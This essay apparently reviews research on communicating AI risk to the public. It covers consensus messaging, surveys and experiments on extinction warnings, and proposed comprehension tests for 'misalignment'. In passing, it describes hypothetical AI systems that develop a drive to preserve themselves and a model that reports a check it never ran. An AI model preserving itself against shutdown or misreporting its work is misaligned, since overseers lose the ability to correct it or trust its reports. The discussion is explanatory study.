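When experts agree, telling people so is a common way to persuade them, known as *consensus messaging*. The usual example is the statement that 97% of climate scientists accept that people are causing climate change. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, tested what else people infer from such a figure. They asked a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans to consider five hypothetical levels of agreement among climate scientists (50%, 75%, 90%, 97% and 99%). At each level, participants reported their own belief in human-caused climate change and judged the scientists' skill and bias.

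Among the 847 people who received no other information, belief rose by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale for each extra percentage point of agreement. Moving from 50% to 97% would therefore raise it by about 11 points. The same increase in agreement also changed opinions of the scientists:

| Rating (0–100) | Change for each extra point of agreement |
|---|---|
| Skill of scientists who accept human-caused climate change | +0.15 |
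| Bias of scientists who accept it | +0.11 |
| Skill of scientists who reject it | +0.11 |
| Bias of scientists who reject it | +0.11 |

High agreement can make experts seem both more skilled and more biased, because a field can reach near-unanimity either when its members are good at finding the truth or when they all lean the same way. Not everyone responded as the average did. For 26% of participants, more agreement tended to lower belief, and 54% believed less in human-caused climate change at 99% agreement than at 97%. Changes between two such close figures may be partly noise, though 99% might also look suspiciously close to unanimity.

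Orchinik and colleagues estimate that 45% of the message's total effect on belief came from changes in how participants saw the scientists. The figure was 40% and 9% in two further samples, so the size of this share is very uncertain. Some participants also read a paragraph on the long history of climate science, which raised belief by about another 2.4 points and the perceived skill of scientists who accept climate change by about 2. A paragraph on the institutions that keep bias in check had a less certain effect on belief.

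Consensus messages can work for AI too, at least when they are about its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments based on the *gateway belief model*, in which learning that experts agree can lead people to change other opinions. Messages about consensus made people perceive more agreement. Perceiving more agreement was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness. The link through beliefs was stronger when people thought scientists worked together poorly, and the link through hope was stronger when they thought scientists worked together well.

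Neither study shows how to report a question on which experts are divided. The AI messages reported expert agreement about uses of AI that are good for society. Orchinik and colleagues included an even split, but as one of several hypothetical levels of agreement, on a subject where scientists actually agree and most readers already have an opinion. Their slope compares more agreement with less, so it doesn't show whether readers who hear about a split believe a claim more or less than readers who hear nothing about experts.

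A writer who wants a consensus message about AI risk can choose a claim that most experts accept. For example, Field's 77% figure supports the statement "Most experts in one survey think that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks." But readers could mistake this to mean that most experts expect a catastrophe.

### Three short drafts

Here are three ways to tell a general reader about the disagreement in a couple of sentences. The first uses two opposing quotations. Christiano's comes from Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, and the opposing one comes from a participant in Field's survey who was asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk.

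> Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term". Another expert says it is a misconception that AI "will eventually behave in a way that will destroy humans".

This version, which quotes individual experts, is the liveliest but has the least support. Readers can't tell whether each speaker represents half the field or a handful of people, and Koehler's results suggest that saying how many experts hold each view would only partly correct the impression. The two experts were also considering different AI systems, since Christiano was speaking in September 2026 and the other expert answered a survey published in 2025. Quotations are more useful for showing how someone reasons, once the reader knows how common the view is.

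The second draft gives a distribution.

In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless. The middle answer was 5%, but the average was 16%, because some researchers gave much higher figures.

Koehler's participants judged agreement more accurately from a count alone than from a count with quotations, which is some reason to prefer this version. But his counts recorded how many experts took each side, and a spread of probabilities is harder to read. The date has to stay in, because AI changes a lot in three years and the same people might answer differently after the events of 2026.

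Chatbots' estimates vary far less than those of human experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. A reader who consulted several chatbots could easily conclude that the matter was close to settled.

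The third draft gives a reason.

Experts who think AI will remain a tool that people can switch off tend to consider the danger overstated, while those who expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tend to take it more seriously. Tests on today's systems have not settled who is right.

Field's correlations support the first two sentences, including the word "tend". Dieckmann and colleagues' survey gives a reason to include them, because readers who know what the experts disagree about may be less likely to assume that one side is stupid or paid off. This is a guess, since the survey didn't test any explanations on readers. The draft also risks false balance, because it describes two positions without giving numbers. Readers may picture two equal camps, but at least a fifth of Field's participants seem to have agreed with something from each.

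The second and third drafts each make up for the other's main weakness, and together they are under 90 words. I would put the distribution first, so that readers see how widely opinions vary before they read the two positions.

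## What tests of AI risk messages have measured

Most experiments on jargon, hedging and disagreement used topics such as vaccines or unemployment. Fewer studies tested warnings about AI itself. These mostly measured how dangerous people thought AI was, what they thought governments should do about it or which message they said would make them act, and hardly any measured what people had understood.

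### Early tests of articles and videos

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes one of the first experiments, which was part of a nationally representative survey. People who read a message about social progress supported AI more than those who read one presenting AI as a Pandora's box. Adding pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference.

In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis, of the Existential Risk Observatory, showed 500 American and Dutch people a news article or video about extinction risk from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no control group. Georgiadis also counted any increase in a person's estimate as a gain in "awareness", so someone who understood the argument and rejected it would have counted as a failure.

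Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles on AI catastrophe. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope. The article that covered only the dangers raised perceived risk the most. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the risk of extinction "extremely low", and 9% of them called it "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. This article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

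All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency. The hopeful one had the highest average, and an automatically generated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum reported that hope creates more support for regulation. But the differences in their results could be due to chance. The hopeful article also gave readers information about solutions that the fearful one left out, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from that of content. Johanna warned that she had "tested too many things without robust hypotheses".

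Her articles explained that a catastrophe could come from misuse or from misalignment. The results she reported don't show whether readers could tell the two apart afterwards.

### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* studied a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin wrote the study together, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

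About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before-and-after surveys for 89 of them. These 89 chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers in order of size, so it can jump a whole range when only a few people cross the 60% line.

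People who knew less about the subject were more likely to raise their estimates. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Knowledge of the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 (60%) | 6 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 (20%) |

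The newcomer and expert groups are tiny. Nine of the 15 newcomers moved up, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 84%. The experts' downward shift comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, but they call the result tentative. They also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and a talk full of new arguments could lead people to conclude that they had known little beforehand.

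These figures can't be applied to the public because the audience chose to attend. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched participants agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In comparison, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who would never attend a talk with that title might react quite differently to it. The matched group may not represent the audience either, because 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because the talk annoyed them, the remaining answers would overstate how persuasive it was.

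Without a control group, the surveys cannot show that Soares's arguments caused the change. Outside news is unlikely to have moved so many people in about an hour, so something about the evening probably did. But it could have been Kestin's questions, the mood in the room or a feeling that the organisers wanted higher numbers. Anonymous answers reduce that last pressure but don't remove it. Having a randomly chosen second group answer the follow-up survey before the talk would have shown how much answers shift just from seeing the same question twice.

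Participants' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign of greater clarity, but it could equally be the overconfidence that Scharrer's team found in readers of easy texts. The survey had no questions that tested understanding, such as why Soares thinks humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, which could have helped to decide between these explanations.

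### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Warnings about extinction might make people less worried about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three preregistered experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

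The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of present harms | First measurement (2024) | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
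| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 (no clear effect) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May, no clear effect) | +0.07 (no clear effect) |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (May, borderline) | +0.11 (no clear effect) |

"No clear effect" here means the result was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many without a correction would very likely produce some false positives. The 0.42-point fall in perceived impact is the only sign of distraction in the table, and it did not reappear in June.

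The February increase suggests that reading about extinction can make people slightly more worried about present harms too. But the control group read nothing, so any text about AI's power might have had the same effect.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites them as showing that the claim that talk of extinction distracts from current harms "simply is not true". That is too strong, because critics make the claim about institutions as well as the public. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks their argument into steps, including that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that these distract from current harms. It questions several steps, but accepts that abstract warnings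 could cause some distraction if they explicitly play down current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also treats the effects on funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

Ratings are a poor test of those effects because a person can rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a regulator with 50 inspectors has to decide where to send them.

Hoes and Gilardi measured how seriously people took the two kinds of risk, but not whether they understood how either might happen. Someone could rate AI as highly capable of causing a catastrophe while picturing an attack by armed robots.

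### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Participants in the June experiment thought AI was much more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Some campaigners conclude from results like this that public campaigns should begin with harms people can relate to their own lives and should not try to mobilise people around extinction (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*).

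A survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It included three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The aim was to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, prevents people from giving everything a high score.

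Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. The paper's summary says existential risk came last "across all demographics", but the detailed results place it fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message could noticeably lower its average. This happened to mental health, because of a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, people picked mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Different messages about extinction might also have scored better.

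The ranking only compares messages with each other, so a message about extinction could rank low and still persuade people. For example, an extinction message that would persuade 8 people in 100 to sign a petition would lose most comparisons with a jobs message that would persuade 12. Researchers would need a control group and a real petition to find out whether the extinction message persuades anyone. A weakness of the jobs theme is that people in focus groups, though they cared deeply about jobs, rarely connected the threat to political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

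Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for not mentioning extinction in messages about AI risk. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI that rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And people engage more with information they can connect to their own experience, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, whereas reports in August 2025 of suicides linked to chatbots coincided with a rise in searches for "AI regulation".

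Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Johanna's results count somewhat against the first one, since people who read her frightening article became more worried and more willing to support a pause. The television film *The Day After* is another difficult case, because Trippenbach and colleagues accept that it changed opinion on nuclear weapons in 1983 by showing mass death. They explain this by saying that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

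In the paper, campaigners advise other campaigners. Two of the four writers, Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, work for the Seismic Foundation, which does research to find groups of people who would respond to messages about AI risk and take action. In a footnote, all four count themselves among those "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They still want to prevent a catastrophe, and they hope public anger about AI's effects on children and jobs will produce laws that help. A law passed after a suicide linked to a chatbot might require safety tests before release and independent audits, and impose legal liability. These measures could also apply to more dangerous systems.

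One objection is that this changes the subject instead of explaining it. A parent can sign a petition about chatbots without learning why anyone expects a superintelligent AI to escape human control. If the campaigner's main worry is extinction, Soares's case for speaking plainly applies too.

The objection doesn't apply to campaigners whose main worry is jobs or children. Others can mention both everyday and catastrophic harms, as Trippenbach and colleagues partly recommend when they say that campaigns should deliberately link everyday harms to wider reform. But changing the subject could also backfire as a tactic. The researchers concede that a campaign about children might end with age limits for chatbots, which would satisfy the public and do nothing about catastrophic risk. Supporters who had never heard the argument about catastrophic risk would have no reason to ask for more.

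### How to test whether readers understood

Trippenbach and colleagues did not check whether people understood the 18 slogans they were choosing between, and people can choose a slogan without understanding it. The closest thing to a comprehension question about an AI risk term is in the reading test that Hou and colleagues used to screen out careless readers of their packet of warnings. Readers had to pick the meaning of "goal drift", and the correct option was that an AI's objectives gradually shift away from their original purpose. They took the test straight after reading the article, and anyone who knows the ordinary meaning of "drift" had a good chance of guessing the answer.

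Other researchers measured understanding of AI in general. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy on their factual knowledge of AI and automation. For the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people defined AI in their own words and rated their agreement with nine statements. They then read one of five definitions, all describing AI as a way to find patterns in large amounts of data, and rated the statements again. Understanding improved by the institute's measure, though only 21% of participants said their understanding had changed. The study had no comparison group that read no definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

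The nine statements also show how hard it is to write a fair test on a disputed subject. "AI is designed to search for patterns in data" is uncontroversial, but experts disagree about whether "AI can develop a consciousness". If a test marks either answer to the second statement wrong, it measures whether people agree with those who wrote the test.

Asking people how well they know a term doesn't test whether they understand it. Field had AI experts rate their own familiarity with "instrumental convergence" but didn't ask them to define it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports an experiment in which people made economic decisions and predicted what a generative AI system would choose on a person's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. This design is a better model because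 participants had to apply their idea of how AI behaves, and the researchers could compare each prediction with what the AI chose.

No published study appears to have asked readers of an explainer to restate or apply the word "misalignment". Such a study would first need a text that commits itself to one meaning. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) includes a definition on which an AI is aligned if it does "that which we want it to do", and no examiner could mark answers about the bank's loan assistant without knowing who "we" are. Suppose instead that the text defines misalignment as a mismatch between what a system does and what its developer intended, and explains that passing tests doesn't reveal a system's goal. The questions could then look like this:

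| What it tests | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | In your own words, when is a model misaligned? | When it doesn't do what its developer intended |
| Applying | A bank trains an assistant to recommend its most expensive loan. A customer asks for the cheapest, and it recommends the most expensive. Is it misaligned by the article's definition? | No |
| Switching definitions | Would it be misaligned if the word meant a mismatch with what the customer wants? | Yes |
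| Inferring | A model passes twice as many tests of the same kind as before. Does this prove that it has the goal its developer intended? | No |
| Recognising limits | A model reports a check that it never ran. Does this prove that it has a hidden goal? | No, and it doesn't rule one out |

Two markers could score the first question without knowing which text each person had read. People who had read an unrelated article should also answer all five questions, because some would get the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. A second test a month later would show how much readers remembered.

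The study would also have to measure understanding separately from agreement. Researchers could test understanding by asking, "According to the article, why might a model with the wrong goal pass its tests?", which a sceptic can answer correctly. The question "How likely is this to happen?" measures belief and should have its own scale. Researchers could then distinguish readers who reject the argument from those who never followed it, which none of the tests of AI risk messages could do.
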